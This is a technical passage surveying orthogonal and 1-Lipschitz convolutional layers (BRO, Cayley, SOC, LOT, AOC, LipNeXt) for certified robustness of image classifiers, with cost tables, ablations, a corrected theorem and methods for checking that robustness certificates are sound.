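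An older method penalizes departures from orthogonality directly, by adding (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss for each layer, where the norm is the Frobenius norm (the root of the summed squared entries). Brau and colleagues show that, with β and the learning rate both at ½, a gradient step on this term alone changes each singular value σ of W (a factor by which W stretches one of its main directions) to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Two steps take a value of 0.8 to 0.944 and then 0.995. In real training the classification loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so.

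The methods that act on the weights let gradient descent move a free matrix V without restriction and compute the layer's actual weights from V with a formula whose output is orthogonal. The Cholesky dense layers described earlier are one example. Cayley and SOC start from A = V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric. Cayley computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. If A is [[0, −1/3], [1/3, 0]], the result is [[0.8, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.8]], a rotation by about 37 degrees. SOC uses the matrix exponential

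exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

and cuts the series after a fixed number of terms. LOT computes (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) · V, the orthogonal matrix closest to V, and finds the inverse square root with Newton's method, which improves an estimate step by step.

Convolutions make this harder because the map from the whole input feature grid to the whole output grid has to be orthogonal, and an orthogonal kernel matrix does not guarantee that. SOC applies its series as a chain of convolutions. Cayley, LOT and BRO work in the Fourier domain, where a convolution with c channels becomes multiplication by a separate c × c complex matrix at each frequency. Each method applies its own formula to all of these matrices.

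Lai and colleagues compare the costs for a layer with c channels, an s × s grid, a k × k kernel and a batch of b images. Here t is the number of series terms or Newton steps, and κ is the ratio n/c for BRO, where n is the number of columns in V.

| Method | Weights built from V | Multiplications per batch | Multiplications per update to build the weights | Numbers stored while building them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
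| Plain convolution | V itself | b·s²·c²·k² | none | c²·k² |
| SOC | exp(V − Vᵀ), t terms | t·b·s²·c²·k² | t·c²·k² | c²·k² |
| LOT | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) · V, t steps | b·s²·c² | 4t·s²·c³ | 4t·s²·c² |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | b·s²·c² | s²·c³ | 1.5·s²·c² |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | b·s²·c² | κ·s²·c³ | 2·s²·c² |

The formulas leave out constants, such as the four real multiplications in each complex one, so they are most useful for comparing the three Fourier methods. With the 588 channels and 16 × 16 grid of the ImageNet networks, building the weights of one layer takes about 2.1 trillion multiplications for LOT with ten Newton steps, 52 billion for Cayley, and 26 billion for BRO with n = c/2. LOT would also have to store 3.5 billion intermediate numbers per layer, at least 14 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, until the backward pass has used them.

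Constraining the optimizer instead removes the formula from the network. The weights start out orthogonal, and every update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix:

X_new = X · exp(A), with A skew-symmetric.

LipNeXt trains this way. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson say this adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight matrix at each update. Neither the forward nor the backward pass has to go through a construction.

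### BRO: orthogonal layers from reflections

Lai and colleagues built BRONet on the block reflector, a formula that numerical software uses when it factorizes large matrices. V has c rows and n columns, n is smaller than c, and no column is a combination of the others. The weights are

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that V's columns span. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P, and P equals its own transpose. Hence

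WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I,

which makes W orthogonal. W reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves every vector perpendicular to that span unchanged. For V = (1, 2)ᵀ the formula gives

W = [[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]],

which sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and keeps (2, −1) where it is.

If V were square, W would equal −I whatever the values in V, so the layer could not learn. Lai and colleagues therefore keep n below c. Even then, a single BRO layer can represent only symmetric orthogonal matrices. It cannot represent the 37-degree rotation from the Cayley example, although two reflections in succession produce it. A deep network has nonlinear layers between its BRO layers, so its reflections do not combine this directly, but Lai and colleagues found networks of BRO layers at least competitive with SOC and LOT.

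A BRO convolution has a free kernel V with c × n × k × k weights and works in five steps:

1. Pad the features with zeros at the border, and pad V with zeros to the same grid size.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to both, separately for each channel.
3. At each frequency, take the c × n complex matrix Ṽ and form I − 2Ṽ(Ṽ\*Ṽ)⁻¹Ṽ\*, where the star means transposing and flipping the sign of the imaginary parts.
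4. Multiply the feature vector at that frequency by this matrix.
5. Transform back and, except on ImageNet, cut off the padding.

The Fourier transform preserves length up to a fixed factor, which the inverse transform undoes, and each matrix in step 3 preserves length. Steps 2 to 4 and the inverse transform therefore form an orthogonal map. The values at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates, so the output is real and the layer has to process only half of the frequencies.

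A case with two channels and n = 1 shows what such a layer can do. Take a one-dimensional grid and let V hold a 1 at its first position in channel one and a 1 at its second position in channel two. At frequency ω, Ṽ is (1, e^(−iω)), Ṽ\*Ṽ is 2, and the formula gives

[[0, −e^(iω)], [−e^(−iω), 0]].

Multiplying by e^(iω) or e^(−iω) shifts a signal by one position. The layer swaps the two channels, flips their signs and shifts them one step in opposite directions. More complicated kernels produce weights spread over the whole grid, because the inverse in step 3 mixes distant positions. Storing such a kernel would be impractical, so the layer must run its Fourier transforms at test time too.

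BRO inverts the n × n matrix Ṽ\*Ṽ directly, so it needs no iterative approximation. Iterative methods can produce layers that are not orthogonal. A skew-symmetric A rotates vectors in a set of perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. If SOC stopped after the fourth power of A, a plane that should turn by 3 radians would stretch by a factor of 1.5, and the layer would no longer be 1-Lipschitz. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, started from a standard random initialization, is still not orthogonal after 50 Newton steps. LOT's designers suggest 10 steps and already recommend 64-bit arithmetic. BRO still has rounding errors, which grow when the columns of Ṽ are nearly dependent.

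BRO clearly saves memory compared with LOT, but the saving over Cayley is less clear because the table gives Cayley a smaller figure. BRO's figure counts each of its four intermediate arrays as a full c × c matrix per frequency. With n = c/2, three of them are smaller, and the total falls from 2·s²·c² to about 1.1·s²·c². The experiments are consistent with the lower estimate. When Lai and colleagues swapped different layers into the same CIFAR network, they could fit 12 BRO layers in memory, but only 6 Cayley layers or 2 LOT layers. BRO also halves the number of trained weights at n = c/2.

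In a standard benchmark network of ten orthogonal layers on CIFAR-100, BRO trained 10% faster than SOC at the smallest width but 21% slower at the largest. BRO took a fifth to a third of LOT's training time. At test time, SOC took nearly eight times as long as BRO at the largest width because it has to repeat its chain of convolutions for every image.

A smaller n saves more training time. On CIFAR-100, reducing n from c/2 to c/4 in a 512-channel BRONet cut the time per epoch from 2.82 to 1.92 minutes, while the share of test images certified at 36/255 rose from 39.7% to 40.2%. The ImageNet model uses n = c/2, and Lai and colleagues report no results there for a smaller n.

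That model's stem and first six convolutions use the GloRo-style penalty, which Lai and colleagues found helpful early in the network, and eight BRO layers follow. Because the ImageNet version keeps the padding, the BRO layers together process 5,168 frequency positions instead of the 2,592 they would process if each removed its padding. This roughly doubles the computation in the layers that already required the most.

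The choice of layer affected certified accuracy much less than computing requirements. In the swap experiment on CIFAR-10, which used generated images and the logit annealing loss throughout, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 78.3% with BRO, 78.2% with SOC, 78.1% with the penalty, 77.7% with Cayley and 76.4% with LOT. The Cayley and LOT networks had fewer layers, so their lower accuracy may be due more to memory limits than to the formulas.

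### Orthogonal kernels without a Fourier transform

Fourier methods transform the features in every layer, so their cost rises with image size. BCOP, one of the oldest orthogonal convolutions, builds an ordinary kernel instead. Its basic piece is two pixels wide and uses a projection matrix N:

y_p = N·x_p + (I − N)·x_(p−1).

The layer splits each feature vector into two perpendicular parts and shifts one of them by a pixel, which preserves the ℓ2 norm. BCOP composes several such layers, horizontal and vertical, with a 1 × 1 orthogonal layer to form one k × k kernel.

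In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues rebuilt this method so that its pieces combine in parallel, and added support for strides, groups and dilation. They measured the result, called AOC, on ResNet-34 with batches of 128 images at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Layer | Training time per batch | Training memory | Test time per batch |
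|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
| AOC | 239 ms | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
| BCOP, original code | 389 ms | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 584 ms | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 664 ms | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |

AOC constructs its kernel once per update, so the relative overhead shrinks as the batch grows. At 512 images per batch, it trained only 13% slower than the plain convolution.

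On ImageNet, Boissin and colleagues report that an AOC network with 53.1 million weights classified 42.1% of the test images correctly and certified 26.3% at radius 36/255. They list LiResNet, with 86 million weights, at 45.6% and 35.0% on the same measures. A second AOC network, tuned for accuracy, reached 68.2% on clean images but certified none, so the orthogonal layers leave plenty of capacity and the loss determines how the network uses it.

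Much of the nine-point gap to LiResNet probably comes from the training recipe and the certificate. Boissin and colleagues did not use last-layer normalization, and they computed the radius by dividing the margin by √2, which is the looser of the two formulas. On CIFAR-10, an AOC network reached 64.3% certified accuracy with their own settings and 75.0% with the CHORD recipe and its generated images, compared with 78.1% for the CHORD network. They did not repeat the run with the CHORD recipe on ImageNet.

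### LipNeXt's optimizer

LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices on the set of orthogonal matrices throughout training. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to an orthogonal matrix X. The product XᵀG is the sum of a symmetric part, which stretches or shrinks, and a skew-symmetric part, which rotates. Subtracting the symmetric part gives the projected gradient

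G − X · sym(XᵀG) = X · skew(XᵀG).

For example, if X = I and G = [[2, 1], [−1, 0]], the symmetric part is [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and the skew part is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. With a learning rate of 0.001, a plain step would shrink vectors along the first axis to about 0.998 of their length. The projected step rotates the plane by 0.001 radians and preserves all lengths.

Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes a lot of computation, so Hu, Hu and Fredrikson truncate its power series at a point that depends on the Frobenius norm of the update A. SOC truncates the same series, but its A determines the whole layer and may contain large angles, whereas in LipNeXt A is a single small step. The last column of the table gives the error when the whole norm is in one plane. The exact exponential rotates that plane by ‖A‖/√2, and the truncated series also changes the length of vectors in it by the amount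 shown.

| Frobenius norm of A | Highest power kept | Largest possible change of length in one update |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | A² | stretches by 0.00002% |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | A³ | shrinks by 0.004% |
| 0.25 to 1 | A⁴ | shrinks by 0.08% |
| 1 or more | exact exponential | rounding only |

The errors are much smaller if the rotation spreads over many planes. A matrix for 4,096 channels has 2,048 planes, so an update of norm 1 spread evenly over them would turn each by only 0.016 radians.

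Small errors still add up over thousands of updates, so the optimizer corrects the weights at the end of each epoch. It computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the stretching factors, and replaces X with UVᵀ. This resets every stretching factor to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to X. The decomposition is slow, but running it once per epoch is practical.

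LipNeXt also had to change Lookahead, which normally averages the current weights with an older copy, because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity with a quarter turn gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents A from the last few steps, halves the sum, and applies the exponential of the result to the older copy. When the steps are small, this moves the weights approximately halfway along the path they took from that copy.

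The printed algorithm feeds the projected gradient X · skew(XᵀG) into Adam, the standard optimizer that rescales each entry by its recent size, and exponentiates the result, which is not skew-symmetric in general. If X is a quarter turn in the plane, for example, the projected gradient is a multiple of the identity, and its exponential rescales X instead of rotating it. A correct implementation has to apply Adam to skew(XᵀG) itself. The result then stays skew-symmetric, because Adam divides entry by entry by a matrix computed from the squared entries, which is symmetric.

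Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the short series by the small learning rates of large models, but the Frobenius norm used in the thresholds also grows with the size of the matrix. Adam moves each entry by up to roughly the learning rate, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entries of 0.001 has norm 4.1, well above the threshold where the optimizer switches to the exact exponential. Typical entries are smaller than that, especially late in training, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do not report how often the optimizer uses each branch.

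### A block that shifts a few channels

LipNeXt mixes information between positions by shifting some channels by one pixel. It splits the channels into five groups. Four groups, each a fraction α of all channels, shift one each up, down, left and right, and the fifth stays in place. Values that leave the grid at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. This operation, S, has no weights and only rearranges values, so it preserves the ℓ2 norm.

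If S always moved the same channels, the rest would never carry information between positions. The block therefore multiplies the features by an orthogonal matrix R before the shift and by Rᵀ after it:

y = RᵀS(Rx).

Because RᵀR = I, this equals

y = x + Rᵀ(S − I)Rx,

which is a linear residual block of the kind LiResNet uses. S − I is zero for the channels that stay in place. With α = 1/16, the setting in the CIFAR experiments, three quarters of the directions in feature space pass through unchanged, and the branch adds to the others the difference between a neighbouring pixel and the pixel itself.

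The bound 1 + K_g would be as loose here as for ordinary residual blocks. The branch can double the length of its input, so the bound is 3 per block, but the folded map, a product of three orthogonal maps, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

LipNeXt's RᵀS(Rx) is mathematically a convolution with a plus-shaped 3 × 3 kernel, though Hu, Hu and Fredrikson call the network convolution-free, which describes how it computes. The kernel's five entries are projection matrices, one for each group, that add up to the identity. With a single shifted group, the kernel would be exactly BCOP's two-pixel piece. Brau and colleagues know of no optimizer that updates a convolution kernel directly and keeps it 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt avoids this problem by training R, a plain square matrix.

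A second orthogonal matrix M, a vector of constants b and an activation complete the block:

z = σ(M · RᵀS(R(x + p)) + b).

The term p is a learned number for each grid position, the same for all channels. The activation σ replaces the first β · c channels by their absolute values and leaves the others alone. Its slope is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, so it never weakens a gradient. With β = ½ it can do exactly what MinMax does, apart from a fixed rotation before and after, and β = 0.75 worked slightly better on CIFAR. (The printed code computes the number of affected channels from the height of the grid instead of the channel count, which on a 16 × 16 grid would make only 12 channels nonlinear.)

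At test time MRᵀ is a single matrix, so a block multiplies each position's features by two c × c matrices, compared with the equivalent of nine for a 3 × 3 convolution of the same width. With 4,096 channels and 32 blocks, R and M together hold 1.07 billion entries, hence the name "1B".

The network has considerably fewer independent weights than parameters because, as in the CHORD layers, orthogonality leaves only about half the entries free. Even fewer are free in R, because a rotation within one group of channels cancels between R and Rᵀ. With α = 1/16, about 11.9 million of the 33.6 million entries in each block can vary independently, or roughly 380 million in the whole network. Comparing parameter counts therefore unfairly favors LiResNet, whose convolutions are unconstrained.

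### What the CIFAR ablations show

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson removed or changed one component at a time in a network with 32 blocks, 2,048 channels and 256 million weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, both in percent.

| Variant | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, a quarter of the channels shifted | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 |
| No shift | 62.2 / 53.6 | 40.8 / 32.0 |
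| All channels shifted | 79.0 / 67.4 | 52.5 / 39.1 |
| No correction at the end of each epoch | 84.8 / 72.3 | 57.2 / 43.3 |
| No Lookahead | 84.4 / 72.4 | 57.4 / 43.5 |
| No position signal | 84.3 / 72.1 | 56.2 / 43.2 |
| Zeros at the edges, no position signal | 84.5 / 72.4 | 56.5 / 43.5 |
| Zeros at the edges, with position signal | 84.6 / 72.6 | 56.8 / 43.7 |

Without the shift, the blocks treat every position separately, and the network can combine positions only in the stem and final pooling. Certified accuracy drops by 19.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.1 on CIFAR-100.

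Shifting every channel also hurts, by 5 to 6 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson suspect that the features then lose information about their original positions. Another possible reason is that when no group stays in place, no direction passes through the block unchanged, so the network loses the skip path that made deep linear stacks trainable in LiResNet. The ablation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

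The two stabilizers each add less than a point. Without the correction at the end of the epoch, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.6 points at 72/255, so the accumulated errors matter.

The last rows compare padding the grid with zeros to wrapping it around at the edges. Earlier orthogonal convolutions pad with zeros to keep features at opposite edges from mixing. Zeros also help here, by 0.3 points on both datasets, when the network has no position signal. When it has one, wrapping around is better by 0.4 to 0.6 points. This fits the view of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson that zeros help mainly by marking the edges, and that a learned signal can do this without discarding any values. The gaps are small, and the paper gives no variation between runs.

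### Must a norm-preserving convolution be a shift?

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shift with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with a k × k kernel and a stride of 1, on an H × W grid that wraps around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves the distance between every pair of inputs if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the whole grid and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign.

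One direction is easy, since moving values around and flipping their signs changes no lengths. The other direction is false as stated, and the printed proof contains an error. The proof begins correctly: a convolution that preserves length must multiply every frequency by a number of magnitude 1. From this it draws two consequences, that the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and that the entries themselves add up to 1 or −1. It then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the N nonzero entries k_1 to k_N:

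(k_1 + … + k_N)² ≤ N · (k_1² + … + k_N²), which becomes 1 ≤ N.

This is true for any nonzero kernel, so it adds no information. The proof then assumes, without justification, that the two sides are equal, which would force all entries to be the same and N to be 1. The kernel (2, 2, −1)/3 satisfies both consequences with three nonzero entries.

A counterexample to the theorem itself needs a kernel that is large compared with the grid. One example is the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 on a cycle of four positions. A convolution on a cycle preserves length exactly when the kernel has length 1 and is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. This kernel has length 1 because its squares add up to 4 · ¼ = 1. Its inner product with itself is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0 when shifted by one position and (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0 when shifted by two, and a shift by three is a shift by one in the other direction.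 The convolution is therefore orthogonal although its kernel has four nonzero entries. Placing these entries in one row of a 4 × 4 kernel on a 4 × 4 grid contradicts the theorem in the two-dimensional form stated in the paper.

The theorem does hold when 2k − 1 is at most the side length of the grid. Two entries of the kernel are then at most k − 1 positions apart in each direction, so different offsets between entries remain different after wrapping around. Suppose the kernel has at least two nonzero entries, and let a and b be the first and last of them, reading row by row from left to right. Consider the inner product of the kernel with a copy of itself shifted by the offset from a to b. Any other pair of nonzero entries with that offset would start after a and therefore end after b, where there are no nonzero entries. The inner product is thus the single term a · b, which is not zero.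 But it must be zero if the convolution preserves length, so the kernel has only one nonzero entry, and its square is 1.

These networks easily meet the condition, since a 3 × 3 kernel on a 16 × 16 grid gives 2k − 1 = 5, well below 16. The error in the proof also does not affect LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound, which relies only on the easy direction.

The theorem covers only convolutions that treat each channel separately. It explains why BCOP can build only shifts on a single channel, because a projection there is either 0 or 1, so BCOP's two-pixel piece either leaves the input in place or moves it by one pixel. With two or more channels, other orthogonal convolutions exist, as BCOP, Cayley and BRO show. The theorem supports replacing channel-by-channel convolutions with shifts, but it does not show that shifts are the best way to mix positions.

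### Minutes per epoch and numeric precision

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson timed the networks on ImageNet on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The last column is calculated for 400 epochs, the length of the LiResNet and BRONet runs.

| Network | Weights | Number format | Minutes per epoch | Hours for 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 32-bit | 5.3 | 35 |
| BRONet | 86 million | complex, 2 × 32-bit | 10.5 | 70 |
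| LipNeXt, 4,096 channels | 1 billion | bfloat16 | 8.9 | 59 |
| LipNeXt, 5,792 channels | 2 billion | bfloat16 | 17.8 | 119 |

The largest model was trained on two such machines, and its time is converted to the equivalent for one machine. LipNeXt with a billion weights thus takes less time per epoch than BRONet, which has about a twelfth as many weights.

If LipNeXt keeps LiResNet's 16 × 16 grid, its backbone performs about 275 billion multiplications per image, 29 times as many as LiResNet's, yet an epoch takes only 1.7 times as long. LipNeXt consists almost entirely of large matrix products in a 16-bit format, the operation that these processors run fastest. Its optimizer computes five more products for each of the 64 weight matrices, which adds about a fifth to the work of the forward and backward passes if each of the eight processors handles 128 images and repeats the update itself.

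Part of LipNeXt's advantage comes from using the bfloat16 number format, which the other two networks don't use, for different reasons. Bfloat16 stores a number in 16 bits and covers the same range of magnitudes as the 32-bit format, but keeps only two to three significant digits instead of about seven. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LiResNet in bfloat16, some computations occasionally overflowed, so they went back to 32 bits. They say LiResNet's loss relies on power iteration and the product of the block norms. Since both formats cover the same range, coarser rounding in one of these steps is a likely trigger, but they do not trace the cause.

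BRONet is hard to train in low precision because its Fourier transform produces complex numbers. Training software handles these mainly as pairs of 32-bit values, so each takes 64 bits, four times as much as a bfloat16 number. Better software support for pairs of 16-bit values could narrow the gap, but the matrix inverses at each frequency would have to stay accurate despite the coarser rounding.

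LipNeXt uses neither power iteration nor complex numbers, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report stable training in bfloat16. They do not say whether they also update the orthogonal matrices in that format. Bfloat16 rounds each number by up to about 0.4%, far more than the optimizer's truncation errors. A change of 0.001 to an entry close to 1 would be lost to rounding, so an implementation should keep the weights in 32 bits.

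## Computing the certificate and checking that it is sound

When training ends, the weights stop changing, and one calculation of the Lipschitz bound serves every image. For LiResNet on ImageNet the procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the weights that will classify the images. Lookahead keeps two copies, and the norms must come from the copy in use.
2. Fold each linear residual block, with its multiplier β and the factor 1/√L, into one convolution.
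3. Compute the norms of the stem, the 12 folded blocks and the two layers of the neck, 15 numbers in all.
4. Multiply them to get K_below. The MinMax activations contribute a factor of 1.
5. Compute K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K_below for each of the 499,500 pairs of classes.
6. Pass each image through the network once, find the top class j, and check that f_j − f_i exceeds K_ji · ε for all 999 rivals.

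Only the last step depends on the image, and it takes little more computation than ordinary classification. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute, while randomized smoothing needs about 100,000 extra passes through the network for a single image. For images that fail the test, Leino and colleagues suggest trying slower certification methods.

The guarantee is proved for exact numbers, but a program computes the radius. The radius will be too large if the program underestimates K_ji, overestimates the margin or measures distance in the wrong units. On ImageNet, BRONet's certified accuracy falls by about 10 percentage points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255, so overstating every radius by 1% would raise the score at 36/255 by about 0.1 points, and a 10% overstatement would raise it by about one point.

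### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The norm of a layer is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over all unit vectors v. Power iteration evaluates ‖Wv‖ at one such vector at a time, so its estimate never exceeds the true norm. Stopping early therefore makes K_ji too small and the radius too large.

Suppose a network has 12 layers with no activations, and each layer multiplies its input by W = [[1, 0], [0, 0.9]]. Each layer has norm 1. An image has a margin of 0.1, which depends only on the first coordinate, and ‖w_j − w_i‖ is 1. An attacker can remove the margin by moving the first coordinate by 0.1, so the true radius is 0.1, which is less than 36/255 (about 0.141). Power iteration starts from (0.1, 1), rescaled to length 1. The table compares its results with those of Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

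| Iterations | Norm by power iteration | Resulting radius | Norm by Gram iteration | Resulting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.902 | 0.343 | 1.046 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.318 | 1.00002 | 0.09998 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.102 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

After ten power iterations, the estimate of each layer's norm is only 6% too low, but the error compounds over 12 layers and doubles the computed radius. The program would falsely certify this image at 36/255.

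A real network usually has a worse starting point than the example. A random vector on LiResNet's feature grid has 150,528 entries, and its component along any given direction is typically about 0.003, compared with 0.1 in the example. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, add that the iteration may never reach the most-stretched direction if it starts exactly perpendicular to it. In the example, starting at (0, 1) would give 0.9 at every iteration.

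Nearly orthogonal layers limit how much underestimated spectral norms can inflate the certified radius. If each layer stretches every direction by a factor between 0.99 and 1, any vector gives a norm estimate of at least 0.99, so the estimates for 12 layers can overstate the radius by at most 13%.

An auditor can check for this fault by rerunning power iteration with many more steps from several random vectors. If any norm rises noticeably, the original certificates relied on a bound that was too low. If none does, that is good evidence of convergence but not proof, because every run could have missed the same direction.

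### Gram iteration bounds the norm from above

Gram iteration works on the matrix itself. It sets M_0 = W and repeats

M_(i+1) = M_iᵀ · M_i.

Each step squares all the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions, so the largest factor soon dominates. The Frobenius norm ‖M_n‖_F is never smaller than the norm of M_n. Undoing the n squarings gives an upper bound on the norm of W:

‖W‖ ≤ ‖M_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

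Stopping early now makes the radius too small, which costs certified accuracy but leaves every certificate valid.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced Gram iteration for convolutions in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. They use the Fourier transform to split a convolution into smaller matrices, and report faster convergence than power iteration. The bound is differentiable, so a training loss can include it.

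Gram iteration converges slowest on nearly orthogonal layers, because their singular values are nearly equal. For an orthogonal matrix with 588 rows and columns, the bound is 10% too high after five steps and 0.08% too high after twelve. Over 12 layers, an excess of 0.08% per layer compounds to about 0.9%, which is acceptable for a valid bound. Each step multiplies two matrices, while a step of power iteration only multiplies the matrix by a vector. The extra computation matters during training, when the norms change at every update, but the final certificate needs each norm only once.

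### What padding does to the norm of a convolution

The Fourier transform gives exact norms for convolutions with circular padding, where the grid wraps around at the edges, but LiResNet's blocks use zero padding, which gives different norms.

The kernel (0.5, 0, −0.5) amplifies waves that repeat every four positions the most, by a factor of 1. On a row of six positions with circular padding, such a wave does not fit a whole number of times, so the norm is only 0.866. With zero padding, waves do not have to fit a whole number of times, and the norm is 0.901. Using the circular norm for the zero-padded layer would understate its norm by 4%, and over 12 such layers the bound would be too small by a factor of 1.6.

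Computing the circular norm on seven positions instead of six fixes this. Zero padding by one position has the same effect as adding a seventh position that always holds zero, so the seven-position circular norm, 0.975, is a valid upper bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) gives a general theorem that bounds the zero-padded norm in terms of the circular norm when the grid is large enough relative to the kernel.

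An auditor can use the same idea to check LiResNet without an iterative estimate. A 3 × 3 convolution on a 16 × 16 grid fits on a 17 × 17 grid that wraps around at the edges, where the Fourier transform splits it into 289 matrices of size 588 × 588. A singular value decomposition of each matrix gives its largest singular value, and the largest of these 289 values bounds the layer's norm, apart from rounding error. The stem needs only one such matrix.

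Power iteration on the actual zero-padded layer avoids the mismatch, as long as the vector has the same grid size as the features. For the kernel above, the zero-padded norm is 0.940 on 8 positions and 0.983 on 16, so an estimate on a smaller grid would be too low.

### The radius has to be in pixel units

Many image pipelines subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, usually 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Subtracting a constant leaves distances unchanged, but dividing by 0.224 makes a change in the green channel 4.46 times larger.

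If the product of norms leaves out the input normalization, the certified radius applies to the normalized values. On the 0–1 pixel scale, the guarantee is only 0.224 times as large, so a certificate for 36/255 would cover about 8/255. Counting the division by the channel standard deviations as a layer of norm 4.46 (1/0.224, from the green channel) fixes this. Folding the division into the stem's matrix before computing the norm can give a tighter bound, because the stem may not respond most strongly to green.

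The certificate covers the 224 × 224 image that enters the network, so resizing can also make the guarantee for the original file larger or smaller. For example, enlarging a photograph by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation, so the certified radius for the original is half the radius for the enlarged image.

To test the units, an auditor should add perturbations to the 0–1 pixel values, measure their ℓ2 norm on that scale, and run the perturbed images through the whole pipeline. Hu and colleagues' paper doesn't state how many power iterations the final certificate uses or whether the inputs are normalized, so both have to be looked up in their published code.

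### Layers that are only nearly orthogonal

A program can skip the norm computation for orthogonal layers and set each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, but this is valid only if the stored weights are exactly orthogonal. Weights trained with an orthogonality penalty are only approximately orthogonal, so those networks need measured norms. Formulas such as the Cholesky construction leave rounding errors, and LipNeXt's weights drift slightly from orthogonality between corrections.

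Brau and colleagues raise the further concern that, because LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, rounding a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 raises its norm to roughly 1.002. LipNeXt applies two such matrices in each of its 32 blocks at test time, and 1.002⁶⁴ is about 1.14. Radii computed with a constant of 1 would then be 14% larger than the bound supports, a difference of more than one point of certified accuracy on the BRONet scale. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do not give the format used for certification, so this calculation shows only that such an error is possible.

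One matrix product is enough to check weights stored in 32 bits, since

‖W‖² ≤ 1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖_F.

For weights rounded to 16 bits, this bound is too loose to be useful, so Gram iteration is a better choice. Either check should use the weights after the last correction, in the deployed network's number format.

### Rounding errors that an attacker can find

Rounding can make a certificate wrong even when the formulas are correct. For example, a true radius of 0.14117646 is just below 36/255, which is about 0.14117647. A program that keeps seven digits rounds the radius up to 0.1411765 and wrongly certifies the image at 36/255.

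Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can find such cases systematically. Their attack searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest and moves exactly the certified distance that way. It then tries many neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the prediction while staying inside the radius. Standard attacks miss these points because the perturbation's length may differ from the radius only in the thirteenth decimal place.

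Rounding also affects the computed length of the perturbation, so Jin and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In the weaker one, a perturbation counts if ordinary software computes a length within the radius. This version succeeded on more than 50% of cases for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. In the stronger version, an upper bound on the exact length must be within the radius. Success rates were lower but still above zero.

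Linear classifiers are the easiest to attack through rounding errors because their certified radius reaches exactly to the decision boundary. A Lipschitz certificate's radius is usually much smaller than the distance to the boundary, so a tiny rounding error rarely places a real adversarial example inside it. Rounding in the seventh digit also affects almost none of the 50,000 validation images, though it matters more when an attacker can choose the image.

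Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding errors. Jin and colleagues found errors ranging from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the data and the model, and could still find attacks within some radii after subtracting 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For a Lipschitz certificate, the safe radius is the lower limit of the margin divided by the upper limit of K_ji.

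The network's own forward pass needs the same care, because the perturbed image goes through it too. If a computed margin can differ from the exact one by at most η, the error can count against the certificate twice, once for the original image and once for the perturbed one. A sound test therefore requires

f_j − f_i > K_ji · ε + 2η.

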